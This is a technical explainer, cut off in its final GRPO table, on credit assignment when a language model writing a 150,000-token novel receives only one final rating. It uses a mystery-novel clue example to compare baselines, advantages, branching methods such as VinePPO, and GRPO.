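# Credit assignment from one final rating over a very long generated text

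## One rating for a whole novel

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many earlier choices contributed to a later result. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its actions to earn more of a numerical reward. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues cite a 1961 paper by Minsky for the name and attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward.

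Long fiction is an extreme case of the credit assignment problem. A language model writes a novel of 100,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one), and a reader or another model acting as judge gives the whole book a single score, with no scores for individual chapters. Training must use that score to make the good choices more likely and the bad ones less likely, even though the score doesn't identify which choices were good.

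Ordinary training on human text avoids the credit assignment problem because it gives the model a right answer at every position. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books, using the original author's next word as that answer. A rating provides no such answers, but it is appealing because it measures the quality of a new book, whereas next-word training measures only how closely the model matches an existing one.

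### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning for language models usually treats each token as a decision. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to express this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step.

The prompt is $x$, and the tokens of the novel are $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$. The state at step $t$, also called the prefix, is the prompt plus everything written so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The action $a_t$ is the next token, $y_t$, and appending it to $s_t$ gives the next state. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model, which gives each possible next token a probability, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits its end-of-text token, which receives the terminal reward $R$. Yuan,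 Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT*, use the same setup and note that most language-model tasks put the whole reward on the last token.

Training aims to maximise the expected rating,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R],$$

where the average runs over all the novels the policy might write for the prompt. (Many set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. That penalty depends on the model's probabilities and has nothing to do with the quality of the book.)

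All the randomness before the rating comes from the policy, because adding a chosen token to the text has only one possible result. This makes text unusually convenient to experiment on, because anyone can save a prefix and have the model continue from it many times, which is not possible with a robot in the middle of a fall. Each continuation is called a rollout, as is each complete novel.

The state also contains the entire book so far, so chapter 2 is formally part of the state when the model writes chapter 29. If the model's context window is too short, or if the system replaces earlier chapters with a summary, the policy acts on less than the full state and may be unable to use details from those chapters.

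### From a score to an update

The policy-gradient formula connects the rating to the parameters. The probability of a whole novel is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a page of introductory teaching material, combines this fact with a rule from calculus for differentiating logarithms. The general form of the result is

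$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

On the left, $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the expected rating fastest. On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that most raises the probability of the token the model wrote at step $t$. The weight $\Psi_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative weight reverses the move. In practice, the trainer estimates the expectation by averaging over as many novels as the compute budget allows. Nearly all work on credit assignment concerns how to choose $\Psi_t$.

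Schulman and colleagues list six choices of $\Psi_t$ that give the same update on average, provided that any value functions in them are exact, but differ in how noisy the update is. The crudest, called REINFORCE, sets $\Psi_t = R$ for every token. Yang and colleagues describe its estimate as unbiased but high in variance. The variance is high because a rating of 7 raises the probability of every token in the novel, including those in bad sentences, and a rating of 4 does the same less strongly, so it takes many novels for good choices to become more probable relative to bad ones.

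One standard repair replaces the total reward with the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards that arrive from a given choice onward:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. A choice cannot affect rewards that came before it, so leaving them out removes noise without adding bias. This helps a good deal in a video game that awards points along the way, but it makes no difference for a novel with only a terminal reward, because every $r_k$ before the end is zero and $G_t = R$ for every token.

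Subtracting a baseline does help. A baseline $b(s_t)$ is a number that may depend on the prefix but not on the token about to follow it, and the weight becomes $\Psi_t = R - b(s_t)$. The average update stays the same because the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one. If $p_a$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a$ after this prefix, then

$$\sum_a p_a \nabla_\theta \log p_a = \sum_a \nabla_\theta p_a = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

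The factor that $b(s_t)$ multiplies therefore averages to zero. With a baseline of 6, training makes the tokens of the novel that scored 7 more likely and those of the novel that scored 4 less likely, which is much closer to what we want. Lecture notes from Stanford CS229 give the expected payoff from the current state onward as a near-optimal baseline.

That quantity is the value function. Its companion is the action-value function $Q$, which also fixes the next token:

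$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t, a_t].$$

In words, $V^\pi(s_t)$ is the average rating over all the ways in which the current policy might finish this draft. Researchers also use "value function", or "critic", for a learned predictor of that average. The advantage is the difference between the two,

$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t],$$

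the expected rating after the choice minus the expected rating before it. For text this simplifies. Choosing a token does nothing except lengthen the prefix, so $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, and the advantage of a token is just the change in the expected rating when it appears on the page. Advantages of neighbouring tokens also add up neatly, because the values in between cancel. If a clue takes forty tokens to write, the advantages of those forty tokens sum to the value of the draft after the clue minus its value before.

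Schulman and colleagues say that using the advantage as the weight gives almost the lowest possible variance. But the advantage is unknown and must be estimated by sampling continuations, by training a critic, or by a mixture such as their Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which blends a critic's predictions with the actual score.

### A clue in chapter 2

Take a mystery novel of 150,000 tokens in 30 chapters of 5,000 tokens each. A reader rates the finished book from 1 to 10. Chapter 2 may or may not plant a particular clue, and chapter 29 may or may not build the detective's solution on it. The expected ratings, invented for the purpose, are these:

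| | Chapter 29 leaves the clue out of the solution | Chapter 29 builds the solution on the clue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Chapter 2 has no clue** | 6 | 5 |
| **Chapter 2 plants the clue** | 6 | 8 |

Without either passage, the book is a competent mystery with some other ending. Adding only the clue, a muddy glove in the hall, doesn't change the rating because readers forget it. Adding only the solution lowers the rating by one point because the detective produces a glove that nobody has seen before and readers feel cheated. Adding both passages raises the rating by two points. Each figure is an average over readers and over everything else in the book that might vary.

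The clue alone does not change the rating, and the solution alone lowers it by 1. If these effects were additive, a book with both would be rated 5, but its rating in the table is 8.

The definitions are easiest to apply to the late choice. Suppose the current policy, on reaching chapter 29, builds the solution on the clue half the time, whatever chapter 2 contains. If the clue is there, the draft's value at that point is 7, halfway between 6 and 8, so writing the solution has an advantage of +1 and leaving it out has an advantage of −1. If the clue is missing, the value is 5.5, and the same solution has an advantage of −0.5. Training should therefore encourage the same chapter 29 passage in one book and discourage it in another, depending on whether the clue appeared 130,000 tokens earlier.

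### How long the texts are

An ordinary length for a published novel is 150,000 tokens. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, collected 30 books from 2024 or later that ran from 67,000 to 214,000 tokens, with a mean of 139,000. They trained on predicting the next chapter rather than on whole books because it was more tractable.

Much of the evidence about credit assignment in language models comes from mathematics, where the texts are far shorter than a novel. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives lengths of about 500 tokens for easy school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. The table compares some of these lengths with the mystery's.

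| Text | Tokens | How many would fit in the mystery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy school mathematics answer (Zhang) | about 500 | 300 |
| Longest context in the mathematics experiments of Yuan and colleagues | 16,000 | 9 |
| Average DeepSeek-R1 answer on the AIME 2025 competition (Zhang) | about 23,000 | 6.5 |
| Coding-agent run, about 64 turns, in one set-up (Zhang) | about 131,000 | 1.1 |
| Average book (Gurung and Lapata) | 139,000 | 1.1 |

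More recent work has often kept to the same range. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports training with answers of at most 16,000 tokens. A model's advertised context window includes the text it reads, so it can be much larger than the longest output the model usually writes. One small Qwen model accepts 262,144 tokens, yet according to *Reasoning Cache* (2026) it almost never writes a reasoning trace longer than 16,000, probably because its developers trained it on outputs up to about that length.

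A coding agent's run can be as long as a novel, and it often gets a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. But the run is naturally divided into the model's messages and the replies from its tools. An error message halfway through also provides useful feedback of a kind that a half-written mystery doesn't contain.

There is less research on fiction. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a story-writing system trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each chapter. It uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores several texts written for the same prompt and credits each by how far its score is from the group's average. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models each write 16,000 tokens of fiction. At the usual sampling temperature,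 a judge model's scores for successive windows of text fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5. The test didn't let the models stop, so some of the decline may come from padding stories that had already ended. Still, a drop of that size within a tenth of a novel suggests that many models would write very weak late chapters at the start of whole-book training.

### Delay, shared credit and noise

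People often call a final rating a "sparse and delayed" signal without distinguishing the several difficulties that phrase covers. These difficulties can occur separately and require different remedies.

Delay is the distance between a choice and the score. In the mystery, at least 140,000 tokens separate the clue from the rating. Delay alone is less serious than it sounds. Suppose a model writes the same book every time, varying only whether it plants the clue and whether it uses it. There are only four possible books, so if ratings were perfectly accurate, rating each book once would show how every combination scores, however many chapters separate the choices from the rating.

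Delay does harm when a method assumes that text closer to the rating did more to cause it. The plainest example is a discount factor, which shrinks the reward a little for each step back from the end. With a factor of 0.9999 per token, the end of chapter 2 would receive less than a millionth of the rating. Yang and colleagues report that language-model training commonly sets the factor to 1, which gives every token the full rating.

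*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of delayed effect. In the first, an early action settles the result and nothing after it matters. In the second, the early action helps only if a later one follows, as when an agent has to pick up a key to open a door much later. The clue is like the key, because waiting for the final score won't show the clue's value if chapter 29 never uses it.

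The number of choices sharing the score creates a separate problem. One rating determines the weights of all 150,000 tokens, and the update adds up their contributions to the same parameters. Zhang notes that if every token uses the same baseline, the variance of the total update grows in proportion to the number of actions times the variance of the reward. If each token counts as an action and all else is equal, going from a 23,000-token answer to the mystery multiplies the variance by 6.5 and the typical size of the error by about 2.6. A short text can have this problem too if it contains many choices that matter about equally.

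Noise in the score would remain even if the book contained one choice. Two readers may give the same novel a 6 and an 8, and so may one reader on different days. With $y$ for the finished text,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid y]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid y)\big].$$

The first term on the right side is real variation in quality between books, which better credit assignment may be able to trace to particular passages. The second is disagreement about the same book, which only more ratings or better raters can reduce.

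Sharing and noise make each other worse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points from all causes other than the choice in question, and the trainer compares eight novels that plant the clue and use it with eight that plant it but don't use it. The expected gap is 2 points and its standard error is 1, so sixteen novels give a fairly strong hint. This works because the trainer knows which choice to look at. Suppose instead that the trainer doesn't know, and that the books also differ in 1,000 choices that have no effect on quality, each of which splits the sixteen novels evenly. About 45 of those choices would show a gap of at least 2 points in either direction by chance.

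The 2023 survey calls a problem sparse only if the outcome hardly varies whatever the agent does, apart from a few rare successes, and says that the literature often confuses sparsity with delay. A rating from 1 to 10 is not sparse in this sense, since most novels would differ in score. The best combination may still be rare. If the policy plants the clue in one book out of ten and independently builds the solution on it in one out of ten, both appear together in one book out of a hundred, and a batch of eight novels has about an 8% chance of containing at least one such book. The survey treats this as a problem of exploration. No method can credit the clue and its solution for a rating of 8 if the model has never written a novel that earned it.

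## What it means for an early choice to deserve credit

The ratings in the mystery's table depend on chapters 2 and 29 together. When the model writes chapter 2, chapter 29 doesn't exist yet, so the clue's value depends on what the model is likely to do 130,000 tokens later. A definition of credit therefore has to specify both what the clue would replace and how the rest of the book gets written.

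### Credit as a contrast

Take the draft up to the point in chapter 2 where the muddy glove might appear. Write one version with the glove and one without it, have the same model finish both in the same way many times, and compare the average ratings. The difference is the glove's credit. Zhang gives the general formula, shown here with one letter changed:

$$\Delta_u(\nu; \rho) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a'}) \;\middle|\; z_u^- \text{ matched},\ a' \sim \nu,\ \rho\right].$$

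The unit $u$ is whatever receives the credit, such as a token, a sentence or a chapter. The model wrote $a$ at $u$, and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution $\nu$. The complete text with $a$ at $u$ is $\tau^{u \leftarrow a}$, and $R$ is its rating. The symbol $z_u^-$ stands for everything just before $u$ that could affect what follows, and it must be the same for $a$ and $a'$. The symbol $\rho$ covers the rest of the procedure: which model continues the text, how far it goes, who rates the result and how randomness enters.

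Changing any of these gives a different quantity. For example, the glove may have positive credit compared with an empty hall but negative credit compared with a cleverer clue. If $\nu$ is the policy's own distribution over what to write next, the contrast equals the advantage. The advantage of a good choice therefore shrinks as the model makes it more often. A model that already plants the clue in nearly every book scores barely above its own average when it plants the clue again.

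Zhang proves that an experiment can estimate the contrast without bias. The experimenter restores the same $z_u^-$, inserts $a$ in one branch and $a'$ in the other, continues both under the same $\rho$, and averages the differences in rating. Both alternatives must be possible at that point. Whether the branches share random numbers or use fresh ones affects the estimate's variance but not its expected value.

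A log of finished books is a much weaker basis. Zhang gives an example in which a log isn't enough to determine even the sign of the credit, and it carries over to fiction. Suppose a story system drafts from a private outline that its log leaves out. Half the outlines call for a glove as a clue, the system plants one in exactly those books, and every book earns an 8. If deleting the glove would ruin the books that have one, while adding a glove to the others would do no harm, the clue's credit is positive on average. If deleting the glove would do no harm and adding one would ruin the other books, the credit is negative. The log is identical in both cases because every book earns an 8, with or without a glove.

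### Fitting the plot and appearing in good books

If a mystery mentions a muddy glove in the hall in chapter 2 but chapter 29 never uses it, the book earns a 6 with or without the glove, so the glove gets zero credit, even though a judge model checking chapter 2 for coherence would probably approve of it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about mathematics in *Rewarding Progress*. A model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to the right answer, so they reward a step for raising the chance of success, whether or not the step is correct or relevant in itself.

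An early choice can also correlate with good ratings without contributing to them. Suppose half the novels open with a patient narrator and average 7, the other half open with a hurried narrator and average 5, and chapter 29 never uses the glove in any of them. Patient narrators notice a glove in 80% of their books, and hurried ones in 20%. Books with a glove then average 6.6, and those without one 5.4. The glove contributed nothing to this 1.2-point gap, which disappears when we compare novels with the same chapter 1.

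Zhang lists two conditions for drawing causal conclusions from logged data. Given the state, the choice must be unrelated to the outcome each option would have produced, and each option must have some chance of being chosen. Text generation largely meets both conditions, because only a random draw decides the next token once the whole prefix is fixed. In practice, though, almost no two sampled novels share a first chapter word for word, so the log contains almost no matched pairs to compare.

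### The clue is worth 3q

Let $q$ be the probability that chapter 29 builds the solution on the clue, and suppose for now that $q$ is the same whatever chapter 2 contains. From the table, the expected ratings are

$$\text{with the clue: } 8q + 6(1-q) = 6 + 2q, \qquad \text{without it: } 5q + 6(1-q) = 6 - q.$$

The difference is $3q$. At $q = 0.1$ the clue is worth 0.3 rating points, and at $q = 0.9$ it is worth 2.7. The readers' tastes and the sentence about the glove are the same in both cases, so the ninefold increase comes entirely from how the model tends to write chapter 29.

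Only $2q$ of this comes from making a good ending possible. The other $q$ comes from preventing a bad one, because a model that produces the glove in chapter 29 regardless of chapter 2 does less damage if chapter 2 introduced it. If a more careful model uses the glove 90% of the time when it exists and never otherwise, the clue is worth 1.8 points rather than 2.7, even though that model's books are at least as good on average. High credit for a clue is therefore not evidence that the model writes well.

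An early choice's credit also depends on who finishes the book. Setlur and colleagues study credit computed by having a different model, which they call a prover, complete the text. A very strong prover solves the problem after both useful and useless steps, and a very weak one fails after both, so either prover gives good and bad steps about zero credit. Similarly, a brilliant novelist who took over after chapter 2 might write a book worth 8 with or without the glove. The glove would then get zero credit, which is correct for the novelist but doesn't help train the model. Setlur and colleagues recommend provers whose chances of success differ after the model's good and bad steps and still correlate with the model's own chances.

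There is no direct estimate of $q$ for current models, but some evidence suggests that it can be low. In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut book summaries off just before the payoff of a known set-up and had six language models continue them. A judge model scored each continuation 1 if it entailed the real payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. With ordinary prompting, the models' average scores ran from 0.48 to 0.66, which is close to neutral. A system that tracked set-ups explicitly raised the averages to between 0.78 and 0.94, but it also put the expected payoff into the prompt, which makes the improvement less surprising.

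In another test by Yun and colleagues, the models had to recognise as the text unfolded that a payoff was due. GPT-4.1-mini detected 58% of payoffs when its prompt mentioned the foreshadowing, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B detected 4.5%. The results come from summaries and fairly small models, and none of the figures is a probability that could stand in for $q$. Still, they make it plausible that fluent models differ a lot in how much a planted clue helps them.

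### Why an early choice can look worthless

At $q = 0$, a perfectly accurate method of credit assignment would give the clue zero credit. The clue might still be essential to the best book the model could eventually learn to write, but credit under the current policy doesn't measure that potential.

The two habits can even interfere with each other during training. Let $p$ be the probability that chapter 2 plants the clue, and keep the assumption that chapter 29 ignores whether it did. The expected rating over all books is

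$$J = 6 + q(3p - 1).$$

Planting the clue more often helps whenever $q$ is above zero. Using it in the solution more often helps only if $p$ is above one third, because otherwise most of the solutions depend on a glove that nobody has seen. With $p = q = 0.1$, training therefore makes the clue slightly more likely and its use in the solution less likely. In an idealised version with one adjustable parameter per choice, equal learning rates and no noise, $q$ falls from 10% to about 2.5% before the clue is common enough for $q$ to start rising. With real sampling noise, the solution might vanish from the training batches before that happens.

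*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves that a severe form of this is possible. In a specially constructed chain of states, the probability of the best action in one state keeps falling until the policy has nearly learned the best action two places away in the chain. The waiting time grows at least geometrically along the chain. The rewards are chosen to make learning slow, so this worst-case result doesn't predict how long learning would take for novels.

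A model that takes chapter 2 into account avoids the conflict, since it can learn to use the glove only in books that have one. It still needs enough books with a glove to learn this, and longer plots make the learning harder. If the payoff requires five later passages and the model writes each with probability one half, then $q$ is 1/32 and the clue is worth about 0.09 points. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a formal example in which the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain that a policy must follow to reach a reward.

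One sensible response is to train the late skill first. A trainer could give the model drafts that already contain the clue and have it write only chapters 29 and 30. Each sample would require 10,000 tokens, and using the clue would earn 2 points more than ignoring it. Once $q$ had risen, the same sentence in chapter 2 would deserve much more credit than before.

### Measuring credit by branching

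The definition of credit also gives a way to measure it, which is to return to a prefix, sample several continuations from each alternative, and compare their average scores. *CounterRoute* (2026) does this for a single choice, whether a model should reason before it answers. For each prompt, the method forces a "think" token at the start of half the answers and a "no-think" token at the start of the other half. The difference between the two groups' average scores determines the credit for that opening token. The other tokens in an answer get credit from comparing that answer with others in the same group.

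A novel has no single obvious fork like this. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, branch all the way through the text instead. Their method modifies PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a training method that limits the size of each update and normally relies on a critic. VinePPO replaces the critic with samples. At each prefix $s_t$ along an answer, the current policy writes $K$ extra continuations, and their average reward estimates the value:

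$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

The credit for a passage is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. Calculating this for every token would take a great deal of compute, so Kazemnejad and colleagues divide each answer into reasoning steps and give all tokens in a step the same credit. By default, they estimate each value from $K = 9$ extra continuations, which the model doesn't train on.

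The VinePPO paper reports tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on school and competition mathematics. Answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long, and an automatic check scored them right or wrong. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods compared. Its training steps took longer than PPO's because it generates more text: 380 seconds against 80 for the small model, and 583 against 312 for the large one. But it needed 9 times fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy with the small model and 2.8 times fewer with the large one, so it got there in about a third and two thirds of the time, respectively. Results improved as $K$ rose from 1 to 3 to 9.

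The same experiments produced some of the clearest evidence about learned critics. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of many prefixes by sampling 256 continuations from each. On the competition problems with the large model, the critic's predictions eventually came within 0.05 of that estimate 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO's. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the critic gave its highest score to the best one little more often than chance (20%) for most of training. Yet it explained 70–90% of the variance in values, a good result by the usual measure. A critic can apparently be good at telling easy problems from hard ones but poor at comparing two ways of continuing the same answer, and credit assignment depends on that comparison.

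The worked examples from Kazemnejad and colleagues also show how credit differs from correctness. In one solution, the two steps that complete the square raised the estimated chance of success by 0.2 and 0.5, and every other step scored zero. In another, a correct rewriting of a fraction scored −0.3 and the routine step after it scored +0.4, though they say neither step was meaningfully wrong or insightful. Some of that swing may be sampling error, but a correct step can also make the model more likely to make a mistake later.

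Branching can't credit an early choice if the current policy never succeeds when continuing from it. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) had a small model find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, with ten arms of ten nodes each, to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded, so every continuation from every prefix scored zero and VinePPO gave every step zero credit. Sampling more continuations didn't help. On an easier puzzle that the model already solved about 20% of the time, VinePPO worked, and in fewer iterations than a GRPO variant.

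Using a stronger model to finish the puzzles also failed. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved 65% and 85% of the puzzles. With these provers, about half or more of the steps received nonzero credit, but the output of the model in training often degenerated into repeated characters, probably because the provers' way of working was too different from its own.

Mixing in puzzles of intermediate size, with five branches of five nodes, succeeded without any change to the algorithm. The choice of easier puzzle mattered, because the model learned from puzzles with only two branches to try two and give up, and from puzzles with very short branches to look up the answer without searching. If this carries over to fiction, training on short mysteries might teach a model to use its clues, provided the stories were long enough that it had to look back for them. None of these studies tested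 that.

### What branching would cost for the mystery

Suppose the trainer branches at the start of each of the mystery's 30 chapters and samples eight continuations each time. A continuation from the start of chapter $c$ covers $31 - c$ chapters of 5,000 tokens, so the total is

$$8 \times 5{,}000 \times (30 + 29 + \dots + 1) = 18.6 \text{ million tokens}.$$

This is as much text as 124 complete novels, all to assign credit within one. With chapters of a fixed length, the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of chapters. Some cheaper plans, also with eight continuations per branch, compare as follows:

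| Where the trainer branches | Finished books to rate | Tokens generated | Equivalent in novels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of every chapter | 240 | 18.6 million | 124 |
| Start of every fifth chapter, from chapter 1 | 48 | 4.2 million | 28 |
| End of chapter 2, with and without the clue | 16 | 2.2 million | 15 |
| Start of chapter 29, with and without the solution | 16 | 160,000 | 1.1 |

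Rating the text may be a bigger obstacle than generating it. Kazemnejad and colleagues report speeds of up to 30,000 tokens per second for their 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors. At that rate, generating 18.6 million tokens would take about ten minutes, although generation with such long prefixes would be considerably slower. A mathematics answer takes almost no effort to check, but the full plan needs 240 ratings of complete novels. A judge model that read every novel in full would process 36 million tokens.

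Even then, the estimates would be rough. If ratings from a given prefix vary as much as they did in the earlier comparison of sixteen novels, the difference between two averages of eight again has a standard error of 1 point, so the clue's credit of 1.5 points at $q = 0.5$ would be hard to distinguish from noise. At $q = 0.1$, the credit is only 0.3 points, and reducing the standard error to half of that would take about 356 continuations on each side, or 100 million tokens for one clue.

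The noise should be smaller for chapter 29 than for chapter 2, where each continuation is longer and the rest of the book is more open. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO's errors shrank as an answer progressed, which they attribute to later steps being more predictable.

### Cheaper places to branch

Branching every fifth chapter avoids generating more than three quarters of the text, but it gives chapters 1 to 5 a single credit. A trainer who wants finer detail has to guess which passages matter.

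Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, analyse how much it helps to guess well where to branch. They call a state improvable if some action there has an advantage above a chosen threshold, and they write $p_\pi$ for the share of improvable states under the current policy. Compared with branching at random, a perfect detector of improvable states reduces the number of samples in their theoretical bounds by a factor of $1/p_\pi^2$ and multiplies the guaranteed improvement per update by $1/p_\pi$. If one chapter in 30 were improvable, these factors would be 900 and 30.

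In place of a perfect detector, the practical method has the model read its own failed answer and identify the first wrong step. It then samples a group of new continuations from just before that step and updates the model only on those. Across ten reasoning benchmarks, this did better than GRPO and than branching at random steps. On coding problems, it learned two to three times faster. The quality of the model's guess about where the first error occurred made a large difference, as error-free prefixes led to a correct answer nearly twice as often as prefixes that still contained an error.

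The method suits some failures of the mystery better than others. If a glove that nobody has seen appears in chapter 29, a model that rereads the book might work out that chapter 2 should have mentioned it. But a book with neither the clue nor the solution earns a respectable 6 and contains no mistake, so a search for the first error would not find the missed opportunity. Samanta and colleagues worked with answers that were either right or wrong, so their results don't show how well a model could find missed opportunities in a novel.

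*LEAF* (2026), a method for training language models that handle speech, generates no extra continuations. It takes the ordinary batch of answers to one prompt and, at positions where the next token was surprising, looks for answers that begin with exactly the same tokens. These answers act as continuations of one prefix, so their average score estimates the prefix's value. The method discards any prefix that only one answer contains. This tradeoff works well for short answers, but two novels would probably diverge within a sentence or so, so they would have no shared prefix to evaluate at chapter 2.

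When credit is measured by comparing finished books, the the effects of separate passages also may not add up to their combined effect. In a book with both passages, removing the clue lowers the rating from 8 to 5, and removing the solution lowers it from 8 to 6. These losses total 5 points, but removing both passages lowers the rating by only 2. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the passages could be added, are one way to divide the gain without counting it twice. VinePPO's step-by-step credits avoid the problem because each starts from the value at which the previous one stopped.

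### Resuming a saved draft

All of this assumes that the experimenter can return to an earlier point in the book. That is easier with a story written without outside tools, because the text is all, or nearly all, that has to be restored. A coding agent may have changed files or contacted a server, and restoring its transcript doesn't undo those actions.

Zhang cautions that feeding a prefix back into a model is not identical to resuming the original process. While generating, a model stores its calculations for earlier tokens in a KV cache. Feeding the text back in recomputes them, and the results differ slightly because computers round intermediate results and the order of the additions depends on how the software groups its work. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks.

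In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) used school mathematics problems to measure how the estimated credit of nearly tied tokens changes when the text is re-fed instead of resumed from the original stored state. He also repeated the exact resumption to see how often its own estimates disagreed. In the main experiment, with four continuations per alternative, re-feeding changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 34% of cases, compared with 15% for repeated resumption. Across six configurations, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Most of the changes were to or from zero, and reversals of sign stayed at about 6% or below.

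These errors showed no consistent direction, so Matteson concludes that averages over many tokens are largely safe. Choosing individual "critical" tokens by their estimated credit is much less reliable, because small errors move tokens across the cut-off. In his test, software that always does the additions in the same order eliminated the discrepancy.

For the mystery, this replay noise is probably minor compared with a standard error of a whole rating point. But it limits how much money can be saved by giving both branches the same random numbers in the hope that they stay similar and their common noise cancels. In Matteson's main experiment, 23% of re-fed continuations differed from the originals within 32 tokens, even though the model always chose its most likely token. Over 140,000 tokens, two runs from the same prefix would almost certainly become different books. A system that also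 writes from an outline, notes or chapter summaries has to save those at every branch point, because the novel's text alone is not the full state.

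## Giving every token the same credit

The simplest way to assign credit is to treat the whole novel as one decision. Every token gets the same weight, the rating minus a baseline, so training makes the whole book more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. The muddy glove in chapter 2 gets as much credit as the dullest sentence in chapter 17. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter texts. It gives most tokens in any single book the wrong credit, but the errors cancel over enough books, however long the books are.

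### Why the average update is correct

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes the complete novel $y$, and $R(y)$ its rating. The expected rating is a sum over all possible novels. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, differentiate this sum in essentially three steps:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

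The second expression follows because the derivative of $\log x$ is the derivative of $x$ divided by $x$. The third splits the log-probability into a sum over tokens, as before. None of this depends on the length $T$, so a sample of finished novels gives an unbiased estimate of the right update whether they are 500 tokens long or 150,000.

The same reasoning at a single position shows how the glove ends up with its own credit. Fix the prefix and the next token, and average over everything that might follow:

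$$\mathbb{E}[R - b \mid s_t, a_t] = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - b = A^\pi(s_t, a_t) + \big(V^\pi(s_t) - b\big).$$

The last bracket is the same for every token that could come next, so it drops out of the average update for the same reason a baseline does, leaving only the advantage.

Suppose the model plants the glove in half its books and builds the solution on it in half of those ($q = 0.5$). Books with the glove average 7, books without it average 5.5, and the overall average, 6.25, is the baseline. The glove then receives a weight of +1.75 when the solution uses it and −0.25 when it doesn't, or +0.75 on average. A dull sentence that makes no difference to the rating also receives +1.75 in some books, but it receives negative weights in others and averages zero. The 130,000 tokens between the glove and the solution don't enter the calculation, so delay alone doesn't stop the model from learning.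 The obstacle is noise, because the dull sentence's weights cancel out only over many books.

### GRPO with four novels

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, applies this idea to a group of texts written for the same prompt. Suppose the current model writes four novels from one premise and readers rate them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The trainer subtracts the group's mean, 6.5, from each rating and divides by the group's standard deviation, 1.12:

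$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

| Rating | Distance from the mean | Credit for each of the book's 150,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −1.5 | −1.34 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 7 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| 8 | +1.5 | +1.34 |

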